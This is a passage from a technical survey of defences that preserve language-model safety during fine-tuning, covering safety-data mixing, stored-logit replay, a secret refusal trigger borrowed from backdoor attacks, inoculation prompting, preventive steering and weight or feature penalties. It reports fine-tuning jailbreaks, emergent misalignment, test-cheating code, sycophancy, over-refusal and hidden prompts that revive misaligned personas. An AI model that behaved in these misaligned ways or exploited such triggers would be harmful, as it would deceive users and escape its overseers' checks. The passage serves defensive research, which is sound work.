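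It can also help to match the safety examples to the format of the user's data. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, for example, trains the model on prompts unlike a typical harmful request, so the model may learn to refuse in one format and comply in the other. *Do as I do (Safely)* (2024) rewrites the safety examples to mimic the user's prompts, and reports that this works even when the data contains several prompt formats. But its main comparison uses a mixing rate of 50%, roughly ten times what Bianchi and colleagues needed.

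### Choosing examples by perplexity gap

Much of the harm from emergent misalignment appears in answers to innocent questions, so adding more refusals is not an obvious remedy. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* instead mixes in ordinary, helpful answers to harmless requests, selecting the ones that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. It selects them from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a public dataset of mostly synthetic conversations.

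The selection compares how well an aligned model and several misaligned models predict the same answer. Each model's loss here is the standard fine-tuning loss on the answer, averaged over its tokens. Perplexity is $e$ raised to this number, and a higher value means that the model finds the answer more surprising. The researchers deliberately trained misaligned models on bad data from several domains, leaving out the domain they were about to test. If $\bar\ell_{\text{mis}}$ is the average of these models' losses and $\ell_{\text{al}}$ the aligned model's loss, the score is

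$$s = \frac{\bar\ell_{\text{mis}} - \ell_{\text{al}}}{\ell_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. Here is the calculation for three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Aligned loss | Average misaligned loss | Score without ε | Score with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| B | 2.00 | 2.60 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| C, a very short answer | 0.02 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.67 |

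For A, the score is $(1.10 - 0.50)/(0.50 + 0.1) = 1.00$. B has the same gap of 0.60 but ranks lower, because even the aligned model gives its answer a low probability. The formula needs $\varepsilon$ for examples like C, which has a tiny gap. Without $\varepsilon$, dividing by C's near-zero loss would put it at the top of the list, and such low losses occur by chance in short answers.

Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, even though the requests were supposed to be harmless. Aligned models nearly always refuse harmful requests and misaligned models often do not, so a refusal produces a large gap. But training on a selection full of refusals made the model give more incoherent answers to general questions, so the researchers dropped every answer with a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" among its first ten words. They admit that this keyword filter is crude and suggest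 using a language model instead.

With this filter and 5% of added data, the method cut emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B by about 94% on average. The filter removes refusals, so a developer also worried about harmful requests would probably have to add refusals separately. A simpler variant skips the scoring and has the original aligned model answer random prompts from the same dataset. This also avoids the extra incoherence that random examples cause when they keep their original answers.

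Scoring adds little computing time per job if a provider spreads it over many jobs. The researchers estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with three misaligned models takes about 0.7 hours on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 80 hours for a hundred fine-tuning runs. The estimate excludes training the misaligned models, which would add two or three hours at the same rates.

### Replaying the model's stored outputs

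The added examples in all the methods so far specify which tokens the model should produce. A developer can also store the scores the aligned model gave to every possible token, and train the model to keep giving similar scores. The idea comes from continual learning, the study of how to train one model on a series of tasks without losing its ability to do the earlier ones. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as Dark Experience Replay (DER).

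Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, applied it to safety by treating alignment as the first task and the user's data as the second. Before fine-tuning, the provider saves a small buffer $B$ of harmful requests with their refusals. For each token of each refusal, it also saves the aligned model's logits $z$, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Training then minimises

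$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\in B}\,\big\|f_\theta(x) - z\big\|^2$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the current model's logits at the same positions and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the buffer.

Plain mixing can make a model refuse more than it did before, while DER penalises changes from the model's original outputs. Suppose the aligned model would begin its refusal with "I" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time, and the stored refusal begins with "Sorry". Under plain mixing, that token has a loss of 1.61 even before fine-tuning, so training pushes the model towards "Sorry". Under DER, the added term starts at zero and grows only as the model's logits move away from the stored ones. DER also needs more storage. With Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the logits for 250 refusals of 100 tokens each take up about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes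 per number.

Alssum and colleagues first aligned their own models on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics, sentiment classification or Python code, with a safety buffer equal to 5% of the task data. On benign data, ordinary fine-tuning gave attack success rates of 66.0% after mathematics, 6.2% after sentiment and 46.4% after code. With DER, all three rates were below 1%, and task scores fell by one to three percentage points.

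DER's advantage is less clear than those figures suggest, because the benign runs did not include plain mixing. Two other continual-learning methods that use stored safety examples also kept the attack success rate below 2%, so any training signal from such examples may be enough when the data is clean. The study did compare DER with plain mixing at a harmful ratio of 10%:

| Method | Mathematics: attack success rate / task score | Sentiment: attack success rate / task score | Code: attack success rate / task score |
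|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% / 22.4 | 78.3% / 94.5 | 86.9% / 20.1 |
| Plain mixing | 5.8% / 21.4 | 6.4% / 94.7 | 7.2% / 19.5 |
| DER | 2.3% / 20.8 | 5.9% / 94.3 | 1.7% / 19.5 |

Both methods removed most of the damage, although plain mixing has an inherent weakness here because the user's harmful examples train the model to answer the same sort of request that the safety examples train it to refuse. DER did better than plain mixing by half a point on sentiment and by 3.5 to 5.5 points on the other tasks. Lisa, which alternates training between the two datasets, did about as well as DER. On mathematics, the attack success rate with DER was only 4.8% at a harmful ratio of 30%, and it was 3.5% at a ratio of 10% with 50 safety examples instead of 250.

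In the same runs with harmful data, DER models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests on three over-refusal tests, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues give no over-refusal rates for the aligned models before fine-tuning, so DER may have caused the over-refusal or preserved it from the aligned models.

Later evidence favours the second explanation. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two publicly released chat models on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. They used the same 500 stored examples with written targets, with stored logits, with both or with neither. Of these examples, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests that sound harmful, paired with helpful answers. The table gives the attack success rate and the share of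 harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused, averaged over three orderings of the tasks.

| Training | Mistral-7B: attack success rate | Mistral-7B: over-refusal | Llama-3-8B: attack success rate | Llama-3-8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Tasks and written targets | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
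| Tasks and stored logits (DER) | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

DER kept each model close to where it began. Llama therefore stayed fairly safe, but Mistral, which had answered about half of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, still did so afterwards. This helps to explain DER's low attack success rates in the earlier study, where the researchers had first given the models thorough safety training. Written targets made both models much safer than they had been, but the models also refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts. On a harder set of harmless prompts, Mistral's refusals rose from 13.0% to 66.4%.

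The figures for written targets may overstate how much over-refusal ordinary mixing would cause. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the loss on the safety examples separately and added it at full weight, so these examples counted for more than their 9% share of the data. In an ordinary mix at the same ratio, they would have less influence on training. The extra refusals did not show up in the scores on the three tasks, which were similar with every method.

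The choice between the two kinds of replay therefore depends on the aligned model. If its refusals are already about right, stored logits preserve them with little over-refusal. If it answers too many harmful requests, only written refusals will improve it, and adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can limit over-refusal. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used both logits and written refusals on Mistral and raised the share of harmless examples in the buffer from 30% to 50%, refusals on the harder set fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, while the attack success rate rose by 1 to 6 points.

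## Using different prompts in training and in deployment

What a language model learns is partly tied to the context of its training. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics, wrapping every problem in a template of fixed text. The fine-tuned model answered 46.42% of harmful requests sent in that template, up from 4.75% before fine-tuning. In a plainer template that the fine-tuning data had not used, the rate rose only from 2.75% to 8.08%. Both tests used the same weights, so most of the lost safety was specific to the training template.

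Anyone who controls both training and deployment can use different prompts in each. One approach fine-tunes the model on the user's data without the deployment prompt, so that the model still refuses harmful requests when that prompt is present. Another trains the model to associate the unwanted behaviour with a prompt that should never appear in deployment.

### A secret prompt that switches on refusals

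A handful of ordinary safety examples does little against a dataset full of harmful ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, made a handful go further by borrowing an idea from backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, a few training examples contain an unusual trigger, and the trained model misbehaves only when the trigger appears. Here the provider of a fine-tuning service plants the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is refusal. The method has four steps:

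1. The provider generates a secret prompt of 150 random tokens, which looks like gibberish.
2. It prepares 11 safety examples, one for each category of harmful request in Qi and colleagues' test. Llama-2-7B-Chat writes the safe answers.
3. It puts the secret prompt before the system prompt of each safety example, leaves the user's examples as they are, and fine-tunes on the mixture.
4. In deployment, it puts the secret prompt before the system prompt of every request, harmful or not.

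If the user uploads $N$ examples and the provider brings the total to $M$, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, u_i)\;-\sum_{i=N+1}^{M} \log P_\theta(a_i \mid c \oplus s_i,\, u_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the system prompt, $u_i$ the request, $a_i$ the answer and $c \oplus s_i$ the secret prompt followed by the system prompt. In the main experiment, $N$ was 100 and $M$ was 111. All the user's examples were harmful, and both kinds of example had the same system prompt, which told the model always to carry out users' instructions. Under plain mixing, the two sums pull against each other. With the secret prompt, the model can lower both by refusing when the prompt is present and complying when it is absent.

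| Attack success rate | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Plain mixing of the 11 examples | Secret prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.27% | 94.91% | 34.91% | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.45% | 75.64% | 60.00% | 14.91% |

The defended Llama model answered ten of the 275 test questions, and the original model answered nine. The rates come from a list of refusal phrases, but GPT-4's ratings agree with them. On the 1-to-5 harmfulness scale, Llama's average was 1.11 before fine-tuning, 4.68 without a defence and 1.22 with the secret prompt. The method worked equally well with LoRA, where the attack success rate was 2.91%.

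The test may overstate how well the method works, because the safety examples and the test questions came from the same collection and covered the same 11 categories. When a language model wrote the 11 harmful questions instead, Llama's attack success rate was 20.73%. That is still lower than with plain mixing, but a provider cannot rely on 11 examples to cover every kind of harmful request.

The secret prompt has to be present in both training and deployment. When Wang and colleagues left it out in deployment, Llama's attack success rate rose from 3.64% to 26.18%. Adding it only in deployment, to a model trained with plain mixing, lowered the rate only slightly, from 34.91% to 33.09%. The provider also has to add the prompt to every request, since it would otherwise need another way to recognise the harmful ones. This adds 150 tokens to each request but apparently doesn't reduce general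 ability. On MT-Bench, the fine-tuned Llama scored 6.02 without a defence and 6.25 with the secret prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.38 without and 8.46 with it.

The prompt must stay secret because a user who knew it could upload training data that breaks the link between the prompt and refusing. One reason to use random tokens is that a user might guess a phrase like "You are a helpful assistant." The provider would also need to stop the deployed model from repeating the prompt to users. Random tokens also did slightly better than readable prompts. Llama's attack success rate was 7.64% when its published safety prompt replaced the secret prompt, and 7.27% with a safety prompt of about 150 tokens written by GPT-4. Longer random prompts worked better than shorter ones, up to about 150 tokens.

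Most uploaded datasets are not entirely harmful, and the advantage over plain mixing was smaller on more realistic data. Wang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of an ordinary task:

| Task | No defence: attack success rate / task score | Plain mixing: attack success rate / task score | Secret prompt: attack success rate / task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 72.00% / 0.48 | 22.55% / 0.47 | 10.55% / 0.46 |
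| Writing database queries | 55.64% / 0.95 | 14.55% / 0.92 | 6.91% / 0.91 |

When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, adding 55 safety examples with the secret prompt cut the attack success rate from 6.55% to 0.73% on dialogues and from 8.73% to 0.73% on database queries. There was no comparison run that mixed in the safety examples without the secret prompt, so the examples alone might have worked as well.

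### Keeping the safety prompt out of training

Lyu and colleagues protect a link between a prompt and refusing that the aligned model already has, rather than creating a new one as Wang and colleagues do. Some developers recommend a safety prompt for their models. Llama 2's, for example, includes an instruction to be as helpful as possible "while being safe". Lyu and colleagues recommend leaving this prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it only in deployment, even though models usually perform best when the prompts in the two match. Their strategy, which they call Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, needs no safety examples or secret prompt.

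The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. The attack success rate is the share of 400 harmful requests that drew a reply to which GPT-4 gave the top harmfulness score. The researchers chose these requests from categories that fine-tuned models often fail to refuse.

| Fine-tuning | Deployment | Llama-2-7B-Chat: attack success rate / maths accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo: attack success rate / maths accuracy |
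|---|---|---|---|
| None | No safety prompt | 2.75% / 20.32% | 27.25% / 71.11% |
| None | Safety prompt | 0.00% / 6.52% | 0.75% / 69.45% |
| No safety prompt | No safety prompt | 11.00% / 33.39% | 22.75% / 72.71% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 18.08% / 33.51% | 27.00% / 73.09% |
| No safety prompt | Safety prompt | 1.08% / 30.00% | 4.50% / 72.40% |

Using the safety prompt in both training and deployment made both models less safe than never using it. This is probably because fine-tuning paired the safety prompt with thousands of plain, helpful answers, so the prompt lost its special link with caution. Lyu and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism well. Switching to a different safety prompt in deployment did not repair the damage, so the loss seems to extend to safety prompts in general.

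For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the fall from 22.75% to 4.50% is mostly the ordinary effect of a safety prompt, which was even larger before fine-tuning. A better comparison is between 4.50% and the 27.00% for the model that had the prompt throughout. The recommended strategy still lost some safety, since the original model with the prompt answered only 0.75% of the requests.

Using different prompts in training and deployment can reduce accuracy. Llama lost about 3.5 points in the runs above, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost less than one. Llama lost much more when it was trained with Alpaca's template and then run with the safety prompt, scoring 21.76% instead of 33.08%. Developers should therefore change only the safety prompt, not the rest of the template. But on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, leaving the safety prompt out of training raised accuracy on easy science questions from 52.95% to 66.04%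 and cut the attack success rate from 21.50% to 2.50%, although this was a single run.

The strategy also helps with harmful requests that safety examples do not cover. Lyu and colleagues mixed 2,483 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into the mathematics data, which almost eliminated harmful answers to direct requests under every template. They then tried 100 prompts that begin like a mathematics problem and end with a harmful request. With the safety prompt in both training and deployment, Llama answered 38% of these without the safety examples and 12% with them. With the safety prompt only in deployment, it answered 5% without the examples and 4% with them.

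All this data was benign, and the strategy relies on the model still responding to a safety prompt after fine-tuning. When the training data demonstrates the unwanted behaviour, a deployment prompt that forbids it may not be enough to prevent it.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is meant for data of that kind. The developer edits the training prompts to include an instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour, leaves the responses unchanged and drops the instruction in deployment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked on the idea at the same time and published separate papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

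Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment uses mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Training on these answers teaches a model to do both. A developer who wants only the capitals can add the system prompt "You always respond in Spanish" to every training example. When the researchers did this with Qwen2.5-7B and then asked it to be concise, 75% of its answers were in English and in capitals, a combination that the training data never contained. When the training prompt called for capitals instead, 96% of the answers were in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

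According to the researchers, the instruction makes the responses less surprising, so training has less to change. For each target token, the gradient pushes up the token's raw score with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.02 without the instruction and 0.90 with it, the push falls from 0.98 to 0.10. Because the prompt already leads the model to write Spanish, the model doesn't have to learn to do so by default. It still has to learn to write in capitals, because the instruction doesn't mention them.

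Another experiment supports this account. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to speak German when its system prompt was "You are Alice" and Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers. When this second stage used a neutral system prompt, the model began to speak German as Bob too. When it used "You are Alice", the model kept speaking Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt did not have this effect without the first stage, so a training prompt stops a trait from spreading to other prompts only if it already elicits that trait.

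The same technique works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 separately on insecure code, examples of cheating at tasks and unpopular tastes in art, each of which makes the model broadly misaligned. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training brought misaligned answers close to zero in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour; the one trained on insecure code, for example, still wrote insecure code. A prompt that mentioned writing code but not the flaws had no effect.

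Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of flawed data: code that cheats on its tests, restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern, mathematics conversations in which the assistant always agrees with the user, and rude replies from an online forum. In the coding experiment, every training solution passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. They inoculated four versions of Qwen-2-7B by training them with instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". Two of these versions wrote more correct solutions than the model had before training, and all four did better than a version trained normally and given a safety instruction only in deployment, which is Lyu and colleagues' strategy. That strategy also did little to stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers in the mathematics conversations.

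Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by trying several on the original model and picking the one that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. The correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour and how well it later protected against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with users much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did.

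An aligned model may also refuse the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to produce bad medical advice or broad misalignment before training, possibly for this reason. A prompt that asked the model to play a villainous adviser did better. The developer must also know which behaviour to name. A provider that cannot inspect each dataset could add a general prompt about malice to all of them. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of task performance when they inoculated clean data, but in one of their settings the model became worse at following instructions.

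Neither study shows that inoculation preserves refusals. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models gave slightly more harmful answers on a refusal test than models trained without inoculation, although the difference was not significant. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked to, and one of the two also complied with more harmful requests in general. A provider would need to protect refusals separately, and Tan and colleagues suggest inoculating before safety training instead of after it.

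### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

If the unwanted behaviour is tied to the inoculation prompt, a similar prompt in deployment may bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt. Without a system prompt, the model seemed aligned. Under other system prompts, up to 31% of its answers were misaligned, and even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced some misaligned answers. The same harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

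The triggers can be hard to predict. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used 3,000 harmless examples and 90 that asked for an unusual answer format, in which the assistant's answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which suppressed the persona in nine of them. Repeating the prompt in deployment brought the persona back almost every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought it back in many cases. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording revived the persona, so the size of the problem depends on the prompt used in training.

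An invented word does not solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model a new token to mark unsafe behaviour. All three prompt cues it tested raised the rate of misalignment, and the model often misbehaved when the prompt negated the instruction or replaced the token with an English synonym.

Dubiński and colleagues found two changes that help. One is to train on responses that the model wrote under the inoculation prompt. For GPT-4.1, this reduced misaligned answers under that prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%, and harmless variants of the prompt no longer triggered any. The other is to include written reasoning before each answer. After training on such data, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run on data from a model that had not reasoned. Both conditions resemble Anthropic's use of the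 method in reinforcement learning, where the model is trained on its own attempts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment there by 75% to 90%, and it has used the technique to train its Claude models. Customers of a fine-tuning service usually upload responses that the model did not write, which is the less favourable case.

Mixing in benign data can hide misalignment in the same way. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a system prompt told it to answer as a Python string, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. Tests for emergent misalignment should therefore include prompts that resemble the training data. A provider that doesn't know which examples are harmful will struggle to choose these prompts.

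### Adding the trait inside the network

Preventive steering supplies the unwanted trait without using words. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to a character trait such as malice or a tendency to flatter. To find it, the developer has the model answer the same questions under a prompt that encourages the trait and under one that discourages it. A judging model removes answers that do not fit their prompt. The vector at layer $l$ is the difference between the average internal states over the two sets of answers:

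$$v^l = \bar h^l_{\text{trait}} - \bar h^l_{\text{opposite}}$$

During fine-tuning, the program adds this vector to the internal state at the chosen layer, for every token:

$$\tilde h^l = h^l + \alpha\, v^l$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. In deployment, the program leaves the vector out and runs the fine-tuned weights as usual.

Lambert says that with steering, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. As a simplified example, suppose the internal state of an aligned model is at 0 along the "evil" direction, and harmful data is easiest to predict at 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until the state reaches 3. If steering adds 2, training has to move the state by only 1, and the state stays at 1 after the developer removes the vector. If steering adds 4, training has to move the state back by 1, so the deployed model ends up at −1, with less of the trait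 than it had at the start.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared preventive steering with inoculation prompting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model on moderately or intensely malicious answers, and a judging model scored its later replies for malice from 0 to 100.

| Training data | No defence | Preventive steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
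| Moderately malicious | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Intensely malicious | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |

Stronger settings of either method blocked the trait almost completely, but they also blocked harmless learning. Grant and colleagues measured this side effect by rewriting the malicious answers in capital letters and checking whether the model still learned to use capitals. Without a defence, 99.4% of its output was in capitals. At the settings in the table, the figure was 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with inoculation. Part of the drop under inoculation may come from their set-up, which trained the model to predict the prompts as well as the responses. But if a customer's data combines a useful skill with an unwanted trait, either method could prevent the model from learning much of the skill.

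Steering and inoculation differ more when the model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues made a model intensely malicious, then trained it further on the same kind of data. Compared with training without a defence, steering lowered the malice score by 61.0 points and inoculation by 0.7. In a milder case, one fixed inoculation prompt worked better than the three they had been alternating, but much less well than steering.

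This difference and the measurements of the training signal both fit the one-number example. Inoculation made the malicious answers easier to predict and reduced the training's push towards malice to almost nothing. Steering reversed that push, and at effective strengths it could make the answers harder to predict. The idea of sparing the weights from learning the trait therefore describes inoculation better than steering, because steering can train the weights to counteract the trait. A random vector of the same size left 98% of the malice in place, so the steering vector has to match the trait.

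Preventive steering probably has an advantage in deployment, because users cannot type a vector into a prompt. However, Dubiński and colleagues did not test whether steered models have hidden triggers, and Grant and colleagues found that the models' behaviour depended somewhat on context. Both defences left some malice, much of which disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. A developer who tests a steered model only under a new system prompt may therefore underestimate how much of the trait it has learned.

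## Penalising change in weights and internal features

A developer can add a penalty to the loss that grows as the model moves away from the aligned model, rather than change the data or the prompts. The penalty can measure changes in the weights, internal states, or output. The first two approaches come from older work on image recognition, and researchers have only recently tested whether they preserve refusals.

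### Distance between weights

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed the simplest penalty of this kind, the squared distance between the current weights $w$ and the starting weights $w^0$:

$$R(w) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|w - w^0\|^2$$

L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", is a small change to weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights and so pulls them towards zero. Zero is an odd target in fine-tuning, because the starting weights hold everything the model has learned. L2-SP instead pulls each weight back towards its starting value, with a force of $\alpha(w - w^0)$ that increases with distance. Li and colleagues worked on image-recognition networks and wanted to improve accuracy on the new task, not to preserve safety. Every penalty they tried that used the starting weights as its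 reference did better than ordinary weight decay, and they recommended L2-SP as the standard baseline.

One variant gives each weight its own price. It borrows from elastic weight consolidation, a method from continual learning, and multiplies each squared change by an estimate $\hat F_{jj}$ of how sensitive the original model's predictions are to that weight:

$$R(w) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_j \hat F_{jj}\,(w_j - w_j^0)^2$$

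Estimating the sensitivities takes data from the original task. For refusals that would mean alignment data, so most developers would need a substitute.

With LoRA, L2-SP adds almost no overhead. The whole change to the weights is the product $BA$, so ordinary weight decay on $A$ and $B$ already pulls the model towards its starting point.

### Why weight distance is a crude measure

A weight penalty depends on how far the weights move, not on how the model's behaviour changes. In LoRA, for example, doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged, so the model behaves the same, but a penalty on changes to the two matrices would be large. Conversely, a small change to a weight that strongly affects the model's responses to harmful prompts could remove refusals while barely increasing the penalty.

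Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, compared changes in weights with changes in function as small image classifiers trained. They measured the distance between two networks' functions as the average squared difference between their outputs on the same inputs. Three networks with different random starting weights began with nearly the same function, and their functions changed in nearly the same way early in training, although their weights were far apart and moving further apart. Within a single run, the function changed more per unit of weight change early in training than later. For most of the run, the distances that the weights and the function moved from one epoch to the next were negatively correlated.

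Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well various measures predict forgetting. In their small image-classification experiment, curves fitted to weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how weight change was measured. The 58% came from weighting each change by sensitivity, as elastic weight consolidation does. Change in the network's internal activations did no better, at 52% to 55%, whereas KL divergence accounted for 96%. Some networks forgot after only small changes, while others changed a lot without forgetting.

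This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that models whose weights moved further tended to be less safe. Their runs were mostly variations on the same benign fine-tuning, so weights that moved further had probably changed in the same way but by a larger amount. Weight distance is less informative when comparing runs on different data, because the weights may move in different directions.

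### Matching features at several layers

Penalising changes in internal features seems a more direct way to preserve what the model computes. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for image models, mainly CLIP, in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. They studied forgotten visual concepts, such as types of traffic sign, and did not test safety or language models.

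CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features. To find out whether fine-tuning had erased a concept, Mukhoti and colleagues used linear probes. They froze the fine-tuned encoder, trained a simple linear classifier on its features for some other dataset, and compared the classifier's accuracy with that of one trained on the original encoder's features:

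$$\Delta_{\text{LP}} = A_{\text{LP}}(\text{fine-tuned}, D) - A_{\text{LP}}(\text{original}, D)$$

A negative value means that the encoder has lost information. The researchers preferred this test to matching images with captions because fine-tuning only the image encoder can misalign it with the text encoder, even when its features still distinguish the concepts.

One study fine-tuned CLIP separately on ten image-classification tasks and, after each run, averaged the change in probe accuracy over most of the other datasets. All six existing methods tested caused forgetting: plain fine-tuning and L2-SP, each with two ways of initialising the classifier, and two methods that also train the text encoder. L2-SP caused the least forgetting.

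The researchers' own method, LDIFS (short for "ℓ2 distance in feature space"), replaces the distance between weights with the distance between features:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{FT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\Phi_{\theta}(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the fine-tuning images, and $\Phi$ is a list that joins the model's internal states from several layers. Each training step runs an image through both the current encoder and the frozen original, then adds the squared difference between the two lists to the loss.

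The table gives accuracy on the fine-tuning task, followed by the average change on the other tasks in percentage points. In these runs, the classifier started from CLIP's encodings of the class names.

| Fine-tuning task | Plain fine-tuning | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.30 / −11.12 | 96.50 / −2.78 | 96.97 / −0.68 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.67 / −8.76 | 99.43 / −2.93 | 99.60 / +1.80 |
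| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98.76 / −5.72 | 98.46 / −2.58 | 98.54 / +0.92 |
| Textures (DTD) | 77.18 / −3.01 | 72.98 / −3.71 | 78.14 / +0.19 |
| General objects (ImageNet) | 82.02 / −1.26 | 80.90 / −0.24 | 82.14 / +0.13 |
| Average over all ten tasks | 91.9 / −4.4 | 90.8 / −1.6 | 92.0 / +0.5 |

L2-SP prevented about two-thirds of the forgetting but lowered accuracy on the new task by about a point. LDIFS prevented almost all of the forgetting without lowering accuracy on the new task. But its lead over L2-SP depends partly on the set-up. When the researchers trained the classifier on its own before training the encoder, the average change on other tasks was −2.6 points for plain fine-tuning, +0.3 for L2-SP and +0.9 for LDIFS. L2-SP still lowered accuracy on the new task by about a point.

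The advantage was clearer when the model learned several tasks in a row. After training on house numbers, then everyday objects, then aerial scenes, the model had lost 6.5 points on house numbers with plain fine-tuning, 4.5 with L2-SP and 0.4 with LDIFS.

Encoders trained with LDIFS forgot less than those trained with L2-SP, even though they moved further from their starting weights. This supports the criticism of weight distance. Matching features from several layers worked much better than matching only those from the last layer.

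There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to refusals. First, a linear probe measures whether information is still present in the features, not whether the model acts on it. Guo and colleagues found that, after benign fine-tuning, language models still detected harmful requests but no longer refused them. A linear probe for harmfulness might therefore show no forgetting in a model that had lost its refusals. Second, the penalty preserves the original model's faults along with its knowledge, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out, and DER has the same weakness.

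### Alternating between safety data and user data

The survey authors' own method goes back to weight distance but measures it from a moving point. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, began with the idea of training in turns. The provider of a fine-tuning service trains for $K_1$ steps on safety data, then for $K_2$ steps on the user's data, and repeats the cycle. This works reasonably well when the safety turns are long, but long safety turns make every job slower. With a harmful ratio of 10%, 900 safety steps for every 100 user steps gave an attack success rate of 37.3%, and 100 safety steps for every 900 user steps gave 48.4%. Without any safety steps, the rate was 51.6%. (Here it is the share of replies to harmful requests that a moderation model flags as harmful.)

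Huang and colleagues suspected that the cause was drift, the distance that the weights travel between the end of one turn and the end of the next. During a long turn on the user's data, the model moves so far towards fitting that data that the short safety turn cannot bring it back. Their remedy is to penalise drift in both turns. Let $f$ be the loss on the safety data and $h$ the loss on the user's data. One cycle of Lisa, starting from weights $w_t$, goes as follows:

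1. Train for $K_1$ steps on the safety data to minimise $f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|w - w_t\|^2$. Call the result $\tilde w_{t+1}$.
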